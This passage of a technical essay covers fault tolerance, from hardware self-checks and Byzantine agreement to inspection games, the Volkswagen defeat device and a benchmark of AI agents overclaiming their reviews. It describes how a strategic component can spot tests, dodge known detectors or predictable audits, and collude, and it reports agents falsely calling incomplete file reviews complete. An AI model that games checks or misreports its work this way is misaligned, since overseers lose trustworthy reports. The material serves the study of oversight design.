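| **Dangerous** | The curtain always signals "clear", and a self-test notices and stops the arm | The curtain always signals "clear", and the arm keeps moving |

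The standard defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect. The rest stay hidden until someone performs a proof test (a thorough manual inspection meant to find them) or until a person steps in and the arm doesn't stop.

Suppose the curtain has dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the diagnostics detect 90% of them, and technicians do a proof test once a year, which is every 8,760 hours. Undetected dangerous failures then occur at a rate of

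*u* = (1 − 0.9) × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Right after a proof test, the chance that the curtain has a hidden failure is zero. After *t* hours it is about *ut*, and just before the next test, at time *T*, it is about *uT*. The average over the year is half of that:

*uT*/2 = 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

So if a person steps in at a random moment, the chance that the curtain isn't working is about 1 in 2,300. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. Detected failures hardly matter if the arm stops at once. Even if the arm kept running during an eight-hour repair, these failures would add only 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 8 ≈ 0.07 × 10⁻⁴.

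Without diagnostics, the figure would be ten times higher, 4.4 × 10⁻³. Testing every five weeks instead of every year would then reduce it to about the same level as 90% coverage. The designer can therefore use more frequent manual tests in place of automatic checks, or the reverse.

Forcing a faulty component to stop works only if stopping is safe, as it is for a robot arm but not for an aircraft's flight computer. The component must also fail at random and behave the same way in tests as in use, so the method is unsuitable for components that can tell when they are being tested.

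### Hardware that gives wrong answers

These checks are necessary because hardware doesn't always stop when it breaks. According to *Automatically Tolerating Arbitrary Faults in Non-malicious Settings*, designers of practical distributed systems usually assume that components only crash or lose messages, even though bit flips have often occurred in data centres and disrupted large services.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) recounts a series of incidents in the digital control system of a large airliner that nearly grounded all aircraft of that type. It also describes an experiment in which researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions. Over many thousands of runs, Byzantine faults caused several system failures, mostly because of marginal timing. Radiation damaged the registers that keep the time, so the chip transmitted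 slightly off schedule. Some receivers could then accept a message that others rejected, even if its content was correct.

Ordinary processors can also compute wrong results without any sign of error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. One of them made a consistent mistake in encryption. Text encrypted on that core decrypted correctly there but turned into gibberish on any other core. A program that checked its own work on the faulty core would have found nothing wrong, so the two halves of a self-checking pair need to be physically separate.

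The problem has grown with the number of chips. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, far more than cosmic rays would explain. At that rate, a training run on 16,000 processors would include about 16 that sometimes compute wrongly. These figures include only corruption that someone eventually noticed.

### Making receivers do the checking

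A self-checking pair works because the working component can cut off the faulty one's output. When components belong to different machines or different owners, none can cut off another's output, so the receivers have to discard any message that a correct sender couldn't have sent.

Gabriel Bracha worked out how to do this in the 1980s, without signatures and with no limit on message delays. His method has two parts, reliable broadcast and validation. Reliable broadcast makes a faulty sender choose between one value for everybody and no value at all. Take four programs, of which D is faulty. D tells A and B that a pallet weighs 412 kg, and tells C that it weighs 156 kg. Nobody accepts a value straight away:

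1. **Echo.** Each program tells all the others which value it received from D.
2. **Ready.** A program that holds three echoes of the same value, possibly including its own, sends everybody a "ready" message for that value. It also does this if it holds two ready messages for the value.
3. **Accept.** A program accepts the value once it holds three ready messages for it.

The value 156 can get at most two echoes, from C and from D itself, so no correct program becomes ready for it. The value 412 can get three if D echoes it. Suppose D sends this echo only to A, to try to make A alone accept the value. A becomes ready and sends a ready message to the others, but one such message isn't enough to make them ready. If D stops there, no correct program accepts a value. If D also sends a ready message to B, B holds two and becomes ready. C then holds two, from A and B, and becomes ready too. All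 three accept 412 kg, including C, to which D had sent 156.

Validation deals with messages that are consistent but wrong. Suppose each program must next send the median of its own accepted weight and the first two others to arrive. The accepted weights are 410 from A, 412 from B, 413 from C and 440 from D. D could correctly send 412 or 413, depending on which messages reached it first. Reliable broadcast gave all the receivers the same list of weights, so if D sends 430, they can try every combination, see that none gives 430, and treat the message as missing.

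Bracha used these tools to build a randomised agreement protocol that needs more than 3f components to tolerate f faults, whereas an earlier protocol by Michael Ben-Or needed more than 5f (*Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus*, 2024).

Coan (1987), in *Achieving Consensus in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computer Systems*, turned Bracha's idea into a compiler. A designer writes a protocol that tolerates only crashes, and the compiler converts it into one that solves the same problem and tolerates Byzantine faults. Only the compiler needs a proof against Byzantine behaviour. One version of the compiler needs more than 4f components and doubles the running time, and the other needs more than 3f and triples it. With either version, the resulting protocol sends many more bits. Coan used the compiler to produce a protocol for approximate agreement that needed 3f + 1 components,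 when the best previous one needed more than 5f.

The compiler accepts only deterministic protocols in a particular form. As Coan admits, few such protocols were available, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility result rules out many deterministic solutions when delays have no limit.

Gil Neiger and Sam Toueg developed similar translations for synchronous systems, where delays do have a limit. Bazzi and Neiger (1993), in *Simplifying Fault-Tolerance*, found a series of translations that trade the number of faulty processors they tolerate against the number of rounds they take. They proved that nobody can improve either number without making the other worse.

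### What preventing equivocation buys

Signatures make it possible to include the evidence in the message itself. Several groups had proposed giving each machine a small piece of trusted hardware that prevents equivocation, and had built systems that needed only 2f + 1 components instead of 3f + 1. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) showed that the hardware alone doesn't make this reduction possible.

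They define non-equivocation as a guarantee about numbered messages: no component can get two different messages validated under the same number. By signatures they mean proofs of origin that a receiver can pass on for others to verify, which they call transferable authentication. For a network with no limit on delays, the number of components needed to tolerate f Byzantine faults is then:

| | No transferable signatures | Transferable signatures |
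| --- | --- | --- |
| **Components can equivocate** | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| **Components can't equivocate** | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

Three components, A, B and C, are enough to show why neither tool works alone. A broadcasts a value, and at most one of the three is faulty. All correct components that accept a value must accept the same one.

Suppose first that nobody can equivocate but there are no signatures. A is correct and broadcasts "heavy", but its messages to C are slow. B is faulty and behaves towards C exactly as if A had broadcast "light". C can't wait for A, because A might have crashed after broadcasting "light" to B, and in that case C would have to accept "light" based on B's messages alone. So C accepts "light" and A accepts "heavy". B misreported A's broadcast without equivocating, since it gave C only one version.

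Now suppose that messages are signed but A can equivocate. A signs "heavy" for B and "light" for C, and the messages between B and C are slow. Neither B nor C can wait for the other, which may have crashed, so each accepts the value it received from A. When they later exchange these values, the signatures prove that A is faulty, but B and C have already accepted different values.

With both tools, A can't sign two values under one number, and B can't misquote the value A signed. Two quorums of f + 1 out of 2f + 1 components may share only a faulty member, but if that member can't equivocate, it can endorse only one value, so the quorums still can't choose different values. Signatures let each quorum show its endorsements to everyone else.

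A shared channel can serve a similar purpose. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, trace the 3f + 1 bound to equivocation and note that more than 2f components suffice if every component receives every message.

Clement and colleagues go further and give a general way to turn a protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates Byzantine faults, without extra components or messages. Each message carries a number, everything its sender has sent so far, and all the signed messages the sender has received. The receiver runs a fresh copy of the sender's program on the messages the sender received and checks that it produces the same outputs. It then checks each of those messages in the same way. If any check fails, it discards the original message.

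In the warehouse, suppose the camera and the scale sign their own readings. The inspection program stops after item 36 and then tries to send "all inspected". It has to attach the signed readings behind that message, but it has readings for only 36 items and can't forge the rest. When the supervisor's copy of the program runs on those readings, it doesn't produce "all inspected". Others will accept a report from the faulty program only if a correct program would have sent it.

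The translation is impractical as it stands, because the receiver replays almost the system's entire history for every message. Clement and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reusing earlier checks and agreeing on checkpoints.

Using fewer components requires some part of each machine to be trustworthy. *uBFT* (2022) describes this part as a trusted base that may fail only by crashing. Madsen, in a 2023 doctoral thesis, uses trusted hardware to keep companies that share a business process from lying about which steps they have taken. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) points out that systems with trusted hardware tolerate any faulty minority only for a weak form of agreement. If the agreed value must come from a correct component, the group again needs more than 3f members.

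### Guards that run along

*Nysiad* (Ho, van Renesse and colleagues, 2008) describes a more practical design, which keeps live copies of every component so that it doesn't have to replay history. Each component has at least 3f + 1 guards, counting itself. Every guard runs a copy of the component's program and feeds it the same inputs in the same order. A message from the component counts only if f + 1 guards sign that their copies produced it too. At least one of these guards is correct, so a faulty component can't get an invented message accepted. Ho and colleagues tested the design on a simulated network.

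A faulty component can still be selectively silent. The inspection program might answer every "are you alive?" message, so that nobody suspects a crash, but ignore every order to re-inspect an item. It could even claim that the orders never arrived. Ho and colleagues prevent this with credits, signed permissions that a component must collect from its guards before it can process its next batch of inputs. Each credit lists the waiting messages known to the guard, and a component that uses the credit must process all of them. The component needs enough credits that, for each of its neighbours, at least one comes from a correct guard. To keep answering the "are you alive?" messages, the program therefore has to process the re-inspection orders as well. Otherwise it stops, and the system treats it as crashed.

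Messages took about three times as long to get through. With f = 1, each ordered broadcast from a component to its guards takes at least nine messages. The simulation assumed unlimited bandwidth, so a real network might slow down more. But components that send many messages at once can spread much of the overhead across those messages.

### Inputs and choices that carry no proof

None of these methods can force a component to tell the truth about something only it has observed. Coan says that his compiler can't make a faulty processor report its input accurately. In the example of the four programs, the receivers rejected 430 in the second round, but they accepted D's first message, 440 kg, because a pallet could well weigh that much. Ho and colleagues have the same problem with clients outside their system, which they treat as trusted.

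*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The program that turns readings into reports may have worked perfectly, so checking the report takes other weather stations or a satellite image. Similarly, if the camera in the warehouse signs its pictures, the signature shows that the inspection program didn't alter the picture of item 30, but not that the camera was pointing at item 30.

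Free choices are just as hard to check, because every choice a protocol permits is correct behaviour, whatever the motive. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system whose users decide how much space to contribute. If users may contribute nothing, no check can expose a freeloader unless the designers change the rules, for instance by setting a minimum. A language model that decides whether a scratch on item 30 is serious enough to report has a similar freedom. Receivers can check that it quoted the camera's data correctly, but if the instructions leave the decision to its judgement, they can't distinguish a self-serving judgement from any other.

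The order in which messages arrive also gives a component some freedom. D could send either 412 or 413 in the second round, and nobody could prove which weights had reached it first. The designer can limit this freedom by making the result depend as little as possible on arrival order.

### When silence does harm

A component that can no longer send false messages can still send none, and it may fall silent at the worst moment. When a battery overheats, a monitoring program that sends no alarm does as much damage as one that reports the battery is cool.

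For such tasks, a missing message has to trigger an action. The battery program can send "all cool" with its evidence every ten seconds, and the alarm goes off if a message doesn't arrive. Unless delays have a known limit, the supervisor must accept some false alarms. PeerReview, built by Haeberlen and colleagues, marks a component that doesn't acknowledge a message as suspected rather than faulty. Correct components stop communicating with a suspect until it responds, which isolates a component that never answers but lets a slow one rejoin.

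Adding checks can also do harm by blocking correct output more often. An overly strict comparison will disconnect healthy pairs over rounding differences, and a receiver that requires too much evidence will discard true reports when some of that evidence is lost. Under IEC 61508, these would count as safe failures for the robot arm, but they are dangerous where people depend on the output.

### Holding back irreversible actions

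Evidence helps most if it arrives before anyone acts on the report. Haeberlen and colleagues rely on detecting faults afterwards, and say that this alone isn't enough where a fault can do irrecoverable harm, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine.

The usual rule is therefore to allow reversible steps immediately and delay irreversible ones until the evidence has been checked. When the inspection program sends "all inspected", the warehouse can move the pallet to the loading bay at once, because workers can always move it back. The truck leaves only after the supervisor has checked signed readings for all 100 items. Similarly, a program that manages files can move a file to a recovery folder immediately, but permanently delete it only after someone has confirmed that a backup exists.

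Whether to wait for the evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose one report in 1,000 is false, the evidence exposes 90% of false reports, and a truckload of uninspected goods costs the company $50,000. Waiting then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45 per truck, so it's worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. The 90% corresponds to coverage in a self-checking pair. The calculation requires a stable rate of false reports, so it doesn't work for a component that misreports more often when more is at stake.

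The designer also has to decide in advance what happens if the evidence never comes. The truck should simply stay where it is. For a valve that must open before a boiler bursts, opening is the safer default, even though the released steam can't be recovered.

Finally, a component that requests an action shouldn't be able to carry it out alone. In a self-checking pair, a broken half can't reconnect the line by itself. Similarly, the inspection program may request that the truck leave, but a separate program should check the evidence and open the gate. Evidence about earlier steps can't show what a component will do next, so a component with direct access to the files could submit valid evidence for deleting one file and then delete another. If it can only submit a request, and a separate program deletes exactly the file named in that request, the deleted file is the one that was checked. In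 an AI agent, that separate program can be the harness, the software that already carries out the model's tool calls.

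## What changes when misreporting is strategic

The calculation for the truck used a false-report rate of one in 1,000, whatever the load is worth. That is reasonable for bit flips, which are as likely on a cheap load as on an expensive one. But the inspection program might come from a contractor that earns a bonus for every truck that leaves on time, and the program might skip inspections on busy days when nobody is checking. It could still send one false report in 1,000 on average, but the false reports would be concentrated on the days when they earn the contractor the most and go unchecked.

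A misreport is a component's account of its own actions that doesn't match what it did, whatever the cause. Misreporting is strategic if it depends on what the component gains by it and on whether the component expects a check. This definition describes behaviour, so the component doesn't need to understand what a lie is. A few lines of code that skipped an inspection and reported it as done whenever the supervisor was logged out would count as strategic misreporting. An AI agent could learn the same habit in training if false reports earned high scores whenever the graders couldn't check them.

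### Four assumptions that fail

Strategic misreporting breaks four assumptions that work well for random faults:

- Faults occur at a steady rate. A strategic component's rate changes with the stakes and the amount of checking, so last year's rate under frequent checks doesn't predict this year's under rare ones.
- Components fail independently. Separately written programs already tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a shared motive can make components misreport together even on easy ones.
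- Tests represent normal operation. A component that can distinguish a test from a working day may behave differently in each.
- Detectors stay effective once known. A checksum catches as many bit flips after its publication as before. But if the supervisor flags every inspection that took less than four seconds, a strategic program only has to wait four seconds before it reports.

The value of a proof test depends on the third assumption. If a component passes 1,000 random tests, testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, because with a higher failure rate it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But a component that recognises the tests passes all 1,000 however often it misreports in service. Its results are therefore no evidence of how often it misreports, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't provide any.

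### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently when they were being tested. US regulators measured the nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive on the spot. The tests followed fixed, published patterns of driving called drive cycles. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised around 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limits and attract enough customers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the drive cycles, so that the cars met the limits during tests. On the road, the software made the emission controls much less effective, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed.

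Such software is known as a defeat device. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had one. The models with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. According to the plea agreement, the software let the company design the 3.0-litre cars to use less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, so they could have a smaller fluid tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services.

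All four assumptions failed here. Emissions depended on whether the car was being tested. Hundreds of thousands of cars failed in the same way, for the same reason. The laboratory test didn't represent driving on the road. Because the drive cycles were public, the engineers knew exactly what the software had to recognise.

The engineers later made the software better at recognising tests. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen added this check to existing cars through a software update, and employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

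The cheating was discovered because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false explanations, including driving patterns and technical issues. In August 2015, against supervisors' instructions, one employee told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer.

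A month later, the EPA warned manufacturers that it would run additional tests to look for defeat devices. Bunker (2015) wrote in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* that the tests could use any driving cycles and conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions office, told a U.S. congressional hearing that "we are going to be unpredictable".

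### Who counts towards f

The Byzantine model already covers all of this behaviour, so a protocol that tolerates f Byzantine components tolerates f strategic ones too. The difficulty is justifying f.

Suppose a protocol runs ten programs and tolerates three faulty ones. If each program misreports on one job in 100, independently of the others, four or more misreport together on about 2 jobs in a million. But if all ten earn the same bonus, and one job in 100 gives them a chance to earn it by misreporting, all ten misreport together on that one job in 100, which is about 5,000 times as often. Each program still misreports on one job in 100, so checking the programs one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

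Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, make this argument about services that nobody controls centrally. They built a backup service in which people store copies of each other's files. Everybody would like to have their own files stored without giving up disk space for others, so any limit on the number of cheats would be arbitrary. Their model therefore divides components into three classes:

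- Byzantine components may do anything, whether or not it benefits them.
- Altruistic components follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating from it.
- Rational components deviate if, and only if, they gain by it.

The model is called BAR, after its Byzantine, altruistic and rational components. The backup service doesn't rely on any altruistic components. It allows any number of rational ones, and needs at least 3f + 2 components in total to tolerate f Byzantine ones. That is one more than the usual 3f + 1. The extra component replaces one that has proposed a value but is slow to complete the process, which the protocol excludes from the final steps because it has an interest in the outcome.

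### Making honesty the best choice

The protocol has to ensure that a rational component never gains by deviating. Some deviations, such as equivocation, leave conflicting signed messages as proof. For example, a component might sign a promise to store a file, then sign a reply with different data. The other components can then punish it.

Silence doesn't prove misbehavior, because nobody else can tell whether a component failed to send a message or the receiver is lying about not getting it. Aiyer and colleagues therefore let each component cut off a silent one until the expected message arrives, much as PeerReview does with suspects. If enough others cut a component off, it loses the backup service, which is worth far more to its operator than the resources saved by withholding a message.

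A component may also have a choice between two permitted messages, only one of which is true. For example, after a delay it should either pass on the command it received from the current leader or report that none arrived. The report would normally be shorter, so a component could save bandwidth by lying. Aiyer and colleagues remove this incentive by padding the report to the length of the longest possible command. A component that sends certain messages too early or too late has to send extra messages as a "penance", designed to outweigh what it could expect to gain from bad timing.

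Aiyer and colleagues prove that honesty is the best choice by going through every message and showing that no component gains by leaving it out, changing it, or sending it early or late. They also show that no component gains by sending extra messages. Following the protocol is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rational component does best to follow it if all the others do.

The proof requires the designer to know the components' goals. Components with unknown goals count as Byzantine, as do components that collude. This limits how far the model applies to AI agents. Ten copies of one language model that cover for each other are colluding, and a developer who doesn't know what a language model learned to pursue in training can't calculate what it would gain from a lie. In both cases the designer again needs a limit on the number of such components.

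### How often to check

Where the gain from a false report is known, a designer can calculate how much checking is enough. Say the inspection program gains *g* if a false report goes undetected and loses *L* if a check exposes it, compared with an honest report in each case. The supervisor checks a share *p* of all reports, and a check exposes a false report with probability *d*. A false report then fails with probability *pd*, and the program can expect to gain

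(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pd* *L*.

Honesty pays at least as well if this is zero or less, which means

*pd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

For *g* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the supervisor must check at least 20% of reports. At exactly 20%, a false report gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 9 the tenth time, for an average of zero.

If the gain rises to 9 while the penalty stays the same, *pd* must be at least 0.5, and the supervisor has to check every report. The supervisor should therefore concentrate its checks on the valuable loads. If checks expose only 5% of false reports, checking every report still won't deter a program with *g* = 1 and *L* = 9. No penalty is large enough to deter a kind of misreport that checks can't detect.

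Rudolf Avenhaus, who studied arms-control inspections, derived an equivalent condition for states that might violate a treaty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) also applies the theory to ticket inspections in Munich. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger pays the same on average with or without a ticket when inspectors check 5% of passengers.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) extends the condition to language-model agents and includes the cost of producing each report. Its printed inequality swaps the two costs, but the correct version follows from its payoffs. If honest work costs *c* more than faking it, *pd* must be at least (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *L*). In the example above, *c* = 0.5 would raise the required share of checks from 20% to 30%.

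A penalty works only if it changes what the component does. A fine can deter a contractor because the contractor loses money, but it affects a program's behavior only if the program's code or training makes it act to avoid fines.

### Announcing the rate in advance

Inspection games, a branch of game theory, give a clear answer to whether the supervisor should tell the program how often checks will happen. Suppose a check costs the supervisor $20, and a false report costs the company $1,000 if it goes undetected but only $200 if a check catches it.

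If the supervisor makes no commitment, there is no stable outcome in which the program is always honest. A supervisor who expected honest reports would stop checking to save the $20, and the program would then gain by lying. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. The supervisor checks 20% of reports, so the program neither gains nor loses on average by lying. The program lies just often enough for checks to break even. A check on a false report saves $800 half the time, or $400 on average, so this happens when 5% of reports are false (0.05 × $400 = $20). The company then loses an average of $50 per report.

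If the supervisor instead announces a rate slightly above 20% and keeps to it, the program does best by always being honest. The company then pays only for the checks, about $4 per report. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves this in general. The inspector commits to the same rate as in the game without an announcement, but the other side now obeys the rules. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also assumes that inspectors announce their procedures, and concludes that this leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

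Without a commitment, higher penalties don't make the program more honest. If *L* rises from 9 to 19, the supervisor needs to check only 10% of reports to leave the program indifferent, but the program still lies in 5% of all reports, because that figure depends only on the supervisor's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits its answers. With a commitment, the higher penalty helps, because the supervisor can get honest reports with half as many checks.

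The announcement has to be credible, since a supervisor who believes that all reports are honest will be tempted to skip the checks. A simple program avoids this problem by randomly deciding whether to check each report and starting the check automatically. The checks also shouldn't come from a fixed budget that can visibly run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the other side obeys the rules only while inspections remain, then violates them in every remaining period, up to its planned number of violations.

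### Keeping the sample secret

The supervisor should announce how many reports will be checked, but not which ones. Suppose the program reports on 100 items, 5 of the entries are false, and the supervisor checks 20 entries at random. The first false entry escapes with probability 80/100, the second then escapes with probability 79/99, and so on. All five escape with probability

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

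so the supervisor finds at least one with probability 0.68. That assumes a check always exposes a false entry. If it does so only half the time, the probability falls to 0.41. To find at least one with 95% probability, even perfect checks would have to cover 45 entries.

If the program can identify in advance which 20 entries the supervisor will check, it can put all five false ones among the other 80, and the supervisor's chance of catching any of them is zero. If it can identify only 10 of the 20, that chance falls from 0.68 to 0.45. It is therefore safest to draw the sample after the program has submitted its signed report.

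People can also recognise checks in other ways. In Munich, the theory predicted that fines would just cover the cost of ticket inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suspected this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

A component's reports can even influence which items are checked. If the supervisor checks only items that the program reports as damaged, the program can avoid all checks by reporting every item as sound. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem with AI models that explain which factors influenced their answers. It calculates the best strategy for a simulated agent designed only to maximize its score. When the chance of an audit was proportional to what the agent reported, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully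 and suppressed the other 36.9% completely. When audits didn't depend on the report, it reported every factor truthfully. Making 10% of the auditing independent of the report was enough to get about 98% truthful reporting.

Actual language models behaved similarly when the prompt contained a table of the rewards. Without the table, they adapted much less. The calculation therefore shows what the audit rule rewards, but a model may not respond to those rewards unless it can find out what they are.

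The chance of a check can depend on what the report says, as long as the report that would most benefit a dishonest component isn't the one checked least. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor sets a separate audit probability for each possible report and assumes that the agents will respond in whichever stable way is worst for the auditor. The warehouse could check "all sound" more often than "three items damaged", since inventing damage wouldn't help a program whose goal is for the truck to leave on time.

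### Making it cheap to admit a failure

So far, an honest report cost the program nothing. That changes when something has already gone wrong. The robot arm has dropped item 12, and the program can either admit it or leave it out. Let an admission cost the program *A*, and let a concealed failure cost it *D* if a check exposes it and nothing otherwise. Concealment then costs *pdD* on average, so admitting the failure pays only if

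*A* ≤ *pdD*.

This is the inspection condition again, with *g* = *A* and *L* = *D* − *A*. If the penalty for discovery is 10 and checks expose 10% of concealed failures, the penalty for admission can be at most 1. Making it slightly smaller than the penalty for discovery isn't enough. If it is 5, the supervisor has to expose half of all concealed failures, and if it is 10, all of them.

Training can easily reward AI agents for lying. Suppose an agent couldn't run the tests on its code, and the grader gives zero points for admitting this, zero for a false claim it detects, and full points for a false claim it misses. Lying then never lowers the agent's score, and sometimes raises it unless the grader catches every lie.

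Volkswagen had a lot to lose by telling the truth. According to the plea agreement, supervisors knew that if they disclosed the defeat device, the company wouldn't get the certificates it needed to sell the cars. By 2014 the company had also been selling the cars for years, and a presentation to one supervisor described potential fines for every vehicle. Supervisors chose to keep concealing the device. The company eventually agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the EPA.

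The penalty for an admission can also be too low. If the program can admit "I didn't inspect these items" without penalty, it can skip the work and say so every day. If inspecting the items takes 0.5 in effort, the penalty for admitting should be more than 0.5, so that doing the work is still the better choice, and less than *pdD*, which is 1 in the example above. If *pdD* were only 0.4, no penalty for admitting could meet both conditions, and the supervisor would have to check more often or increase the penalty for concealment.

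Aiyer and colleagues apply the same principle to reports about others. A component that reports another for bad timing would normally receive the resulting penance message along with everybody else, which uses bandwidth. The protocol exempts the reporting component from receiving it, so telling the truth uses no extra bandwidth.

### When nobody can observe intent

One objection is that nobody can look inside a component and see whether it meant to deceive. A false report might be a lie, a bug or a misunderstanding, and with a language model it may be unclear what "meant to" refers to.

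A designer needs to know how often reports differ from a record of what happened and whether this depends on checking, but not the intent behind the reports. For example, the warehouse could install a second camera that the inspection program can't access, and compare its recordings with the reports on 2,000 jobs. Before a random half of these jobs, it would notify the program that a check will follow. If there are 2 mismatches in the half with a notice and 40 in the other half, the misreporting depends on whether the program expects a check. Accidents unrelated to the notice would split this unevenly less than once in a billion trials.

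The road tests of Volkswagen's cars worked in much the same way. The researchers compared emissions in two situations and found a large difference, without any evidence of what the engineers had intended. Prosecutors did need evidence of intent, and the plea agreement cites emails and meetings, including a 2006 meeting at which a supervisor in effect told employees not to get caught. A regulator deciding only whether to approve a car doesn't need that evidence, because the car pollutes just as much whatever the engineers intended.

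A system that ignores intent will also penalize honest components that make mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose 10% of checks on honest reports find an accidental mismatch, and the program loses 9 each time. Because honest reports can now be penalized too, the supervisor must check about 24% of reports instead of 20% to make honesty the better choice. Avenhaus considered passengers who own a monthly ticket but forget to bring it, and found that including them didn't change his results significantly.

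Arms control officials have complained that analysts always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replied that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. Similarly, even for a component with a spotless record, designers can't show that honest reporting is its best strategy without working out what it would gain by misreporting.

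Comparing the two rates also helps choose a remedy. If mismatches are much more common when the program doesn't expect a check, more frequent checks or higher penalties should help. If the rates are equally high, the cause is more likely to be a bug, which no penalty will fix. Equally low rates are harder to interpret, because the program may have detected the second camera and treated all 2,000 jobs as if they would be checked.

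## How often AI agents misreport their own work

Researchers don't need extra monitoring to compare an AI agent's reports with its actions, because the harness usually keeps a transcript of every tool call. If an agent reports that it read a file, but no tool call returned any of that file's contents, the report is false.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench around this comparison. An agent gets a folder of files to review and writes a one-page brief. The prompt also asks how it scoped its review. There are five tasks:

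- audit the security of a billing service (100 files)
- review the configuration of a cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- check a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519 documents)

Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success even though it fails. The agents could have read everything, because all the tools work and even the largest folder fills only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models.

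The test for whether an agent opened a file is lenient. A program counts a file as opened if the output of the agent's tool calls contains even one line that occurs only in that file. Files opened by subagents, the helpers that a main agent can start, also count. Claude Opus 4.8 then compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files, and judges whether the agent admitted not opening them.

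Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading, 80.4% in total. In the other 19.6%, the agent admitted the gap.

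| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
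| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Explicit false claims are stronger evidence of misreporting than silence. An agent that claims to have read 240 proofs after opening 150 has made the same kind of false report as the inspection program that quits at item 36 and sends "all inspected". Silence is harder to judge, although the prompt did ask about scope. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, which looks by far the most honest if only explicit claims count but ranks near the middle if silence counts too.

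A user who receives one of these briefs doesn't know whether the review was complete. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if agents claimed completeness in all 366 complete reviews, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47%, would have been true.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Five tasks are a small sample, even if each model repeats them many times.

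### Missed defects

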